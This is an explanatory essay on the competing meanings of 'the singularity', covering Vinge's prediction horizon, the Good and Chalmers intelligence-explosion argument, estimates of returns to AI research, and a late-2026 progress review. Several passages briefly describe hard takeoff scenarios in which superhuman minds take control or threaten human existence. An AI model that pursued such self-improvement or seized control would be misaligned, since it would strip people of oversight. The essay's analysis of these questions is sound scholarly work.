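The forecast depends on knowing what the opponent wants. A child playing a game against a parent can't be sure who will win, because the parent may be trying to lose. LessWrong's prediction is therefore conditional. If we know a superintelligence's goals, we can expect it to achieve them, even if we don't know how.

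Bostrom thought that people could know superintelligences' goals, because people would build the first ones and influence their values. There might be only a few values that influential people were likely to choose, and the world would then settle into whichever state best satisfied the chosen one. He made the large assumption that the builders would make no serious mistake. He also granted that such predictions would lack detail. People might know, for example, that a superintelligence was maximising pleasure without being able to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve this, or imagine what the result would feel like.

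Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, and he thought economic reasoning would predict some of what several competing superintelligences did. A reply to Hanson on the mailing list suggested that a superintelligence might discover by introspection that all superintelligences will want to merge, which would upset any forecast that assumed they stayed separate. Such predictions can be wrong and still count as forecasts.

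The claim that people could not predict the details of what follows the singularity is therefore consistent and plausible. It does not set a date for the singularity, because people have never been able to foresee the details of the distant future.

### Watching without understanding

Prediction and understanding are different abilities. Someone who understands dice perfectly still can't predict the next throw, and it may also be possible to predict something without understanding it. The programmer Hal Finney, in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), discussed this possibility by comparing people to insects. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, and people do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches live successfully off people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds do without coming close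 to understanding them.

Hanson doubted that people would understand a superior mind as little as a goldfish understands people. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought. He thought that minds capable of abstract thought and general language could grasp much about other minds, including better ones. Damien Sullivan, another participant, went further and called a machine intelligence that people can't understand at all "a bit incoherent" (quoted in Hanson 1998, *Incomprehensible Minds*).

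Sullivan's reason comes from the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with enough paper. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle follow everything it does. But a person could follow each step without understanding the whole, and following every step would take too long to be practical. A billion steps at one per second would take about 32 years. Sullivan's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that there could be minds people could never follow even in principle, but people may well be unable to follow a superintelligence in practice.

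Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view, only an intuition. He also found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but an enormous amount of unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition. People can imagine a creature like that, since much of their own thinking is also unconscious.

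Different people would lose their practical understanding of the world at different times. Sullivan remarked that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, although its builders understand it between them. Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, thought that most people had already reached the point of confusion by 1998, because nobody had an adequate model of modern civilisation.

### A wall or a fog

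Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, with no point beyond which they know nothing. In his July message he argued that people knew more about the year 2098 in 1998 than in 1898, and that they would know still more ten years later. He also argued that experts on banking know things that bear on banking after a singularity. He pointed out that Vinge, who called the future unknowable, admitted to enjoying thinking about it. He asked Vinge to stop using the word "unknowable", which he thought discouraged able people from trying to predict the future, much as an appeal to God's will might.

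In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) defended a mild form of his claim, which he thought very credible, though his intuition still favoured the strong form. The mild form holds that superhuman intelligence is plausible after a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also said that if the transition were slow, speculating would be "a matter of life and death".

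The mild form of the claim is consistent and close to Hanson's view, since he accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict. But it no longer makes the singularity a sharp limit on prediction. Hanson lost patience and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

Vinge's later work keeps both versions. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), an annotated edition of the essay with notes from 2003, still contains the "opaque wall" that science-fiction writers felt across the future. In the notes, Vinge distinguishes a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a soft one, which lasts decades or more than a century. He considered the soft kind much more open to planning, which requires some ability to predict, so on his account the wall is at most a feature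 of a hard takeoff. In his 2005 slides, he allowed that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, wrote that the singularity is always in the future and "will NEVER be reached", because it recedes like the horizon ahead of a ship. He argued that as people approach it, technology increases their own intelligence, so they can see farther. They go on thinking of themselves as human and of the superhuman as something still to come.

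Whether Lorrey is right depends on what limits people's foresight. Let H be the latest year that people can foresee. If they can always foresee 20 years ahead, H is 2018 for people in 1998 and 2046 for people in 2026, and nobody ever reaches it. But if the arrival of superhuman minds in some year S prevents people from foreseeing anything later, H is S for everyone who lives before then. Vinge meant this second, fixed kind of horizon. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and ten years later he still thought the range reasonable. A fixed horizon can have a date, but the historical event is the creation of superhuman minds, and the horizon is only the effect of that event on what people can foresee.

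Accelerating change would produce a third pattern. Suppose people can foresee only as much change as ten years would bring at the pace of the year 2000, and that the pace doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimates. They could foresee almost eight years ahead in 2000, under four months ahead in 2050 and under four days ahead in 2100. The distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so this pattern does not set a date for the singularity either.

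Vinge conceded to Lorrey that a person who became superhuman would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. But he kept the stronger word, "singularity", because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" implies that the same person arrives on the other side. He thought it odd, for example, to describe an embryo's development into a child as crossing a horizon. These are good reasons to expect an enormous change, but they don't show that the limit on prediction is the same for everyone.

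A horizon that depends on the observer can still be a historical fact if the observer is specified. For example, historians could look for the first year about which forecasts made in 1993 did no better than guesswork. That year would vary by subject, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but nobody can predict consumer electronics that far out. Each combination of forecasters, starting date and subject would have its own horizon. Vinge's wall would exist only if forecasts on nearly every subject that matters to people failed at about the same time.

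## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

Vinge's wall depends on the creation of superhuman minds. In the third family of meanings, the intelligence explosion, "singularity" refers to that event or to the feedback process behind it.

### Good's argument

Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965, by claiming that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He also predicted that someone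 would probably build one within the 20th century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

The argument has a gap, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled the gap by reasoning that if people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than people, it could design a machine better than that, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But every step assumes that a more intelligent machine can design something its own designer could not, and the reasoning doesn't establish how large each improvement is.

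### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which exceeds the most intelligent human's intelligence by at least as much as that person's exceeds a mouse's.

1. There will be AI before long.
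2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to create them. If the term covered anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be trivially true.

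Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, meaning a way of building minds that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because making a copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are more promising, since engineers regularly improve them. If copying brains were the only route to human-level AI, the premise would be hard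 to defend, though Chalmers thinks that fast copies of human researchers would help to find another route.

The step from AI+ to superintelligence needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement takes the total past 100 times the starting level. But if a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though every machine still designs a better one. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He still finds proportionality plausible, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they can design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer,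 while an average person would have produced nothing comparable.

### Superintelligence, feedback and speed

Replying to commentators in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. This definition combines an outcome, a process and a pace, any of which could occur without the others.

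Superintelligence could arrive without feedback from machines designing better machines. Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby. Spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would build this machine themselves, and only then ask it to design a successor.

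Feedback could also occur without leading to superintelligence, as in the series that stops at 21%. The "larval" self-improvement that Altman reported in 2025 is also feedback, but this doesn't show how far it will go. Chalmers adds that a system well below human level could in principle start the loop if it were good at improving itself.

Chalmers, like Vinge, does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Vinge doubted that a sped-up dog would ever have a human insight. Chalmers calls a runaway increase in processing speed a "speed explosion" and credits the argument for it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

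### A series that ends after four years

Yudkowsky gave a short version of the speed argument in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and that human-level AIs take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so they fit their next two years of work into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and then three. The total is

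2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4/2^n years remain. About a day and a half remains after ten doublings, and about two minutes after twenty. At the moment of each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the original, where t is the number of years since the start. This is hyperbolic growth with e = 1, and the speed goes to infinity at four years.

Chalmers combined the speed and intelligence explosions by supposing that each machine is both faster and 10% more intelligent than its designer. Within four years, there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level.

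He accepts that physics rules this out. The 49th round, which brings intelligence to 100 times its starting level, would last about a fifth of a microsecond, in which light travels less than 70 metres. Thirteen rounds later, the round would end before light, or any other signal, could cross a one-centimetre chip. Well before then, the AIs would have to manufacture and test new processors in less than a second.

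Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, generalises the point. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Capability would be 1,024 times the original after one year and nearly 69 billion times after two. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date.

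Without infinity, the claim is that feedback could make machines far more intelligent than people before physical limits stop it. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025) put rough numbers on this claim, which doesn't require a mathematical singularity. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they guess that a software-driven explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They give about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time.

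### Software, chips and factories

Good wrote about machines designing machines but did not specify which part of a machine the designer improves. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback through software, chip quality, and the number of chips. Better software makes AI more capable on existing hardware. AI that does chip companies' research makes each chip better, and robots that build and run factories produce more chips.

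They expect AI to automate these areas in that order, with earlier loops still running when later ones begin, which gives three types of explosion. The table shows their rough estimates of the chance that progress would keep accelerating, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The last column shows how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better software) could grow before reaching physical limits.

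| Type | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| AI technology | Chip research as well | Many months, to produce new chips in quantity | 75% | 10^18 times |
| Full stack | Chip production as well | Years, to build new factories | 90% | 10^23 times |

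In all three cases, progress accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. For software, the input is research and the output is efficiency. For AI technology, the combined gains from software and chip research must meet this condition. Each past doubling of hardware research inputs brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though those inputs included more than thinking. The argument is simplest for the full-stack case, where twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots themselves then pushes the output above double, unless scarce raw materials hold it back.

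Davidson and colleagues think it plausible that a software explosion would fade after a thousandfold gain and that slower, hardware-based explosions would follow later. There would then be more than one intelligence explosion, so anyone who spoke of "the singularity" would have to say which one they meant.

Authors also disagree about how much acceleration the word requires. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, require AI to accelerate its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold and would accept a jump to a much faster but steady pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, requires growth that keeps accelerating while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. If AI progress became ten times faster and then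 stayed at that pace, it would meet the first two definitions but not Tadepalli's.

### Estimating the returns to research

Whether a software explosion would accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and r is 1.2. Doubling the total research makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many automated researchers. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work as the last, but the larger workforce will finish it sooner. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7 times, so the next doubling takes longer. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had called for "return on investment curves" of this kind, so that each side could state which historical observations would count against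 its rivals.

Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In this equation r is λ/β. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with e equal to λ − β. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) remarks, the type of curve that failed for world population has returned as a hypothesis about software.

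Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages from three areas of AI research. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and the formula reaches infinity after about 19. They consider an infinite value impossible, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

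Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, for example, divides 0.92 by 0.86 to get 1.07. The efficiency figure combines four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and the effort figure is based on staff growth at AI companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also counts computing power as an input, and weights each input by its share of research spending.

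| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below it. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few techniques that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

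A single number also treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do at all must also grow fast enough. He estimates this from the evaluator METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. On his assumptions, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

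Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the range of inputs to cover the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ more than tenfold.

His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that there can be no explosion unless extra thinking can substitute for computing power. Even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results, a further problem that Phil Trammell raises in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

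The evidence therefore does not show whether r is above 1, and past data may never settle the question. But unlike most claims about the singularity, this one is precise enough that measurements inside AI companies could help resolve it.

### Does "more intelligent" need a single scale?

All of this assumes that one can say which of two minds is more intelligent. Suppose machine A scores 9 for programming and 2 for negotiation, while machine B scores 6 and 7. If both skills count equally, B leads 6.5 to 5.5. If programming counts for 80% of the total, A leads 7.6 to 6.2. Many critics think intelligence is a collection of abilities with no correct way to combine them into a single score.

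Psychologists find that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and they call the common factor g. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that g does not account for creative genius, strategic talent or social competence, and is not useful for animals or machines. Even if g works well for people, abilities that occur together in human brains may not do so in software.

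One answer is to measure intelligence by success across many tasks. Eden discusses a proposal by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which in simplified form is

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × success

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula puts people, animals and machines on one scale. But no general procedure can calculate K, and the weights are still a choice. A machine could get a high total while failing at something people care about a great deal.

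Good's definition largely avoids the problem because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so it scores higher than they do however the activities are weighted. In the example, a machine that scored 10 and 8 would beat both A and B on any weighting. The definition doesn't rank machines that are each better at different things, but it doesn't need to do that to identify an ultraintelligent one.

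Chalmers shows that the feedback argument works for any specific ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability. Programming is the obvious candidate. If each system can write a proportionately better programmer, programming ability explodes, whether or not "intelligence" refers to anything. Other abilities rise with it only if they are correlated with programming, or if skilled programmers can build systems that have them. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. So an explosion in programming ability could occur without producing superintelligence in Good's sense.

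Claims about the size of an increase in intelligence do depend on the scale. If a score doubles with each generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so the logarithm's percentage gains shrink. The same machines would therefore satisfy the proportionality thesis on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers responds by limiting the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence, a rather vague standard. Estimates of r avoid the difficulty by measuring savings in computing power, which has definite units. But Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to weigh such savings against new abilities, so the problem of measuring how much smarter the machines have become remains.

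### Smarter machines or smarter people

Eden argues that "singularity" refers to two different scenarios. In one, superintelligent machines appear and may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology, become superintelligent, and overcome disease and ageing. Eden calls the first artificial intelligence (AI) and the second intelligence amplification (IA), and blames the ambiguity for endless confusion. Vinge's 1993 essay had treated both as routes to the same event.

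The contrast between threat and triumph concerns consequences, and it doesn't separate the two scenarios cleanly, since friendly machines could cure diseases and a small group of enhanced people could dominate everyone else. Eden also describes the scenarios as competitors in a race, so both could be under way at once.

If enhanced people went on to find better enhancements, this would be Good's feedback process with a different starting point, and Chalmers accepts it as a possible intelligence explosion. He measures "greater than human" against present-day people, so enhanced humans can qualify, and he counts brains with implants as artificial. If a single treatment made everyone much more intelligent and nobody could improve on it, there might be superintelligence but no explosion.

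The two versions would probably run at very different speeds. If enhancement worked only through genes passed to children, with 25 years between generations, 49 improvements of 10% would take more than 1,200 years. Implants could be faster, but Chalmers expects the biological core of the brain to limit both speed and design. He therefore thinks enhancement would be at most a first stage, after which people would replace the biological core or build wholly new systems. By then it might be hard to say whether the resulting minds were enhanced people or machines.

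## Whether the definitions can be true together

A definition only fixes how someone uses a word, so any contradiction must lie in the claims that people attach to their definitions. If one writer forecasts steady progress through 2099 and another holds that nobody can know anything about the world after 2040, at least one of them is wrong, whatever each means by "singularity".

Yudkowsky (2007) made a similar distinction when he divided singularity thought into three schools. He had heard many other definitions, but most lacked "separate premises and conclusions". Someone who defines the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, for instance, hasn't said why that moment matters or what follows from it. The three schools do make arguments, and he gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

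| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can forecast fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be far weirder than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the future after smarter-than-human minds exist |
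| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. He was annoyed when people combined the schools into what he called "Singularity paste".

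### Why the core claims fit together

One example is enough to show that the core claims are consistent. Suppose technology keeps accelerating until, in 2040, engineers build minds slightly smarter than any person. Those minds help design better ones over the following decades, and by 2080 daily life is stranger than most science fiction. All three core claims are true in this world.

The definitions also make one another more likely to be true. Accelerating technology would bring smarter minds sooner, and those minds would then speed up technology further. The future would become stranger the more often they improved themselves.

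The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools both assume that technology will produce minds smarter than people. Proof that such minds are impossible would refute the core claims of both schools, but not that of the Accelerating Change school, because technology made by ordinary people can also speed up further technological progress.

### Dated forecasts and unpredictability

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines around 2029 is about a world that people still run, so even a firm believer in Vinge's wall could accept it. But if superhuman minds exist by 2035, his date for the singularity itself, which LessWrong gives as 2045, conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim, because that claim rules out all predictions about the period after such minds appear.

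Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years. Anyone who extends it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim.

The contradiction is real, but a forecaster can avoid it by extending a smooth curve only to the point where machines surpass human intelligence. Vinge did much the same in his 2005 slides, where he assumed that computing would improve exponentially for another few decades and concluded that the result would be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

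A forecaster who also wants to make predictions for later dates can claim only that the details are unpredictable. In 1990, someone could have extended a curve for computer chips to 2020 without foreseeing what people would do with their phones. Similarly, a forecast for 2099 might be right about the amount of computing power but give almost no idea of what it would be used for.

### Smooth curves and a runaway

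A runaway process can grow smoothly. Yudkowsky compares his to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers others of similar size. Let m be the average number triggered. If m is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of about ten, including itself, before the process dies out. If m is 1.1, the fiftieth round contains about 117 improvements. But if each round takes a year, the number of improvements per round grows by 10% a year, which is the ordinary exponential growth that the Accelerating Change school expects.

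The conflict comes from his further claim that progress will move from the speed of human neurons to the speed of transistors. If some technology doubles in power every two years from 2026, it will be about 97 billion times as powerful by 2099. But if smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2040 and cuts the doubling time to one month, the technology will reach that level in the middle of 2042, more than half a century earlier.

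The two forecasts can't both be right about the same technology. But someone in the Accelerating Change school could accept the second by giving up the fixed doubling time, since Kurzweil's law already lets the rate of growth rise. Their predictions would then be less precise, because data from before 2040 would not show how far the doubling time was going to fall. They could still fit a hyperbola to past data and read off a date for the runaway, as von Foerster and colleagues did for population, but that result gives little reason to trust the method. Smooth curves are therefore hard to combine with a runaway, but they contradict it only if the old rate of growth is supposed to continue.

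AI progress has already departed from its earlier rate once. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score. The highest score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. The first reasoning model scored about 137. Two years of progress from there would bring the score to about 149 at the old rate and about 165 at the new one.

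Even the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete. By that rule, a steady gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, so the same progress is linear in points and exponential in task length.

### Unpredictability and a confident forecast of runaway

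As Yudkowsky worded them, the strong claims of the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools contradict each other. The Event Horizon claim is that nobody can predict anything about the time after smarter-than-human minds exist, while the Intelligence Explosion claim is that those minds will keep improving themselves until they are orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones. Even the core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school includes a guess about behaviour, since Yudkowsky calls it a "good bet" that people with brain implants would design better implants. Nobody could make that bet if the argument from chess ruled out all predictions about smarter minds.

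The two claims would be consistent if the horizon were moved from the first smarter-than-human mind to the superintelligence at the end of the process. People might then foresee the runaway but nothing after it. However, the chess argument gives no reason to put the horizon there, because it applies to any player who is better than the forecaster, even one who is only slightly better.

The definitions are easier to reconcile without the word "absolutely". If self-improvement serves the machines' goals, people could expect machines to improve themselves without knowing the designs, just as a weak chess player can foresee the winner but not the moves.

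With these changes, all three schools could be right about the same world. Trends would continue smoothly until smarter minds arrived, a runaway would follow, and people beforehand would foresee the result only in outline. The three strong claims cannot all be true in their original form.

### Bostrom's three components

Nine years before Yudkowsky's essay, in the discussion that Hanson organised, Bostrom separated three things that "the singularity" might refer to: verticality (technology develops extremely fast), superintelligence (superhuman AI is created), and unpredictability (people cannot know what the world will be like after a certain point). These three are features that a future could have or lack, whereas Yudkowsky's schools are bodies of argument.

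Bostrom thought that Vinge believed in all three, but he couldn't tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition. The difference would matter if technology took off and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted the results quite well. If unpredictability is part of the definition, there would have been no singularity, whereas if it is only something Vinge believed about the singularity, there would have been one that he described wrongly.

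Bostrom called it a purely verbal question whether a predictable singularity would still count as one, because both answers describe the same history. Vinge's 1993 essay supports both answers. It calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, which suggests that a predictable one would still count. But it also defines the singularity as a point where old models fail, and by that definition accurate forecasts would mean that there had been no singularity.

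Three features that may each be present or absent allow eight combinations. In the table, verticality means that technology and the economy change as much in one year as they did in the whole 20th century. Unpredictability means that earlier forecasts fail on nearly every subject that matters to people. (If it meant total ignorance, half of the rows would be impossible, because physics rules out some futures in any case.)

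| Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An intelligence explosion takes a year, and the new minds remake the world in ways that no forecast included |
| Yes | Yes | No | The explosion takes a year, but the builders chose the machines' goals, and the world turns out much as they planned |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fast-running copies of human brains, no cleverer than the originals, live through centuries of unforeseen history in a year |
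| Yes | No | No | Robot factories build more robot factories until they run out of raw materials, just when forecasters expected |
| No | Yes | Yes | Superintelligence develops in small steps over a century and slowly leads society somewhere nobody foresaw |
| No | Yes | No | Superintelligence develops over a century and works within ordinary companies and laws, and long-range forecasts hold up |
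| No | No | Yes | Technology barely advances, but trade and government collapse, and almost every forecast fails |
| No | No | No | Progress levels off, and the 22nd century looks much as people expected |

All eight histories are possible, so none of the three features logically requires another. They are not equally likely, because superintelligence would make both rapid change and failed forecasts more probable.

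People who define the singularity by different features will disagree about half of the table. For example, four of the eight rows have either verticality or superintelligence but not both. The table contains one singularity if all three features are required and seven if any one is enough. One contributor to the 1998 discussion expected superintelligence to arrive in small steps and then to work at the pace of the slower people and organisations around it. He called this a surge rather than a singularity, but anyone who defines the singularity as superintelligence would say he had predicted one.

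Whether a period of change counts as a singularity depends on the threshold as well as the choice of feature. Bostrom considered what would happen if mature nanotechnology, which could build almost anything molecule by molecule, arrived before superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, because complex machines would still be hard to design and it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. Those years would count as a singularity if the threshold for verticality were lower.

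### The facts of late 2026

Measures of progress conflict at the end of 2026, so the year is a good test of how much the definitions disagree.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, found that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Progress is less impressive on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

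OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures work inside the company. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The researchers responsible for the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Some of them described developing ideas with an AI assistant for its successor in November.

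METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this conclusion.

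Mathematics has changed even more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The economy has not changed comparably. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years.

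The definitions give the following answers when applied to these facts.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Test | Has it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change in AI | Exponential growth in ability | Yes, on tasks with checkable answers |
| Accelerating science (Clark) | People struggle to keep up | Arguably, in mathematics |
| Economic singularity (Nordhaus) | Growth of 20% a year | No |
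| Prediction horizon | Forecasts fail on nearly every subject that matters | No |
| Feedback | AI speeds up AI research | Yes, if METR is right about Anthropic |
| Runaway feedback | More than three years' progress in less than one | No |
| Superintelligence | AI far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work | No |

The "yes" for accelerating change is weak. Exponential growth has no special date, so a constant doubling time cannot show that a singularity began in 2026 rather than 2020. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of four measures, but those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and AI companies have focused their training.

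Clark's test is hard to apply for different reasons. Nobody has measured how well mathematicians kept up before 2026, and a person could struggle to keep up with 32 famous results in six months while following the rest of science as well as before.

Forecasters have made large mistakes about AI progress in both directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called AI 2027, in which AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this task length was more than a hundred times too high for real work. In the other direction, the blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected AI to speed up research much. But these mistakes were all about AI. Anyone who forecast ordinary productivity growth for 2026 was right, and Vinge's wall would require such forecasts to fail too.

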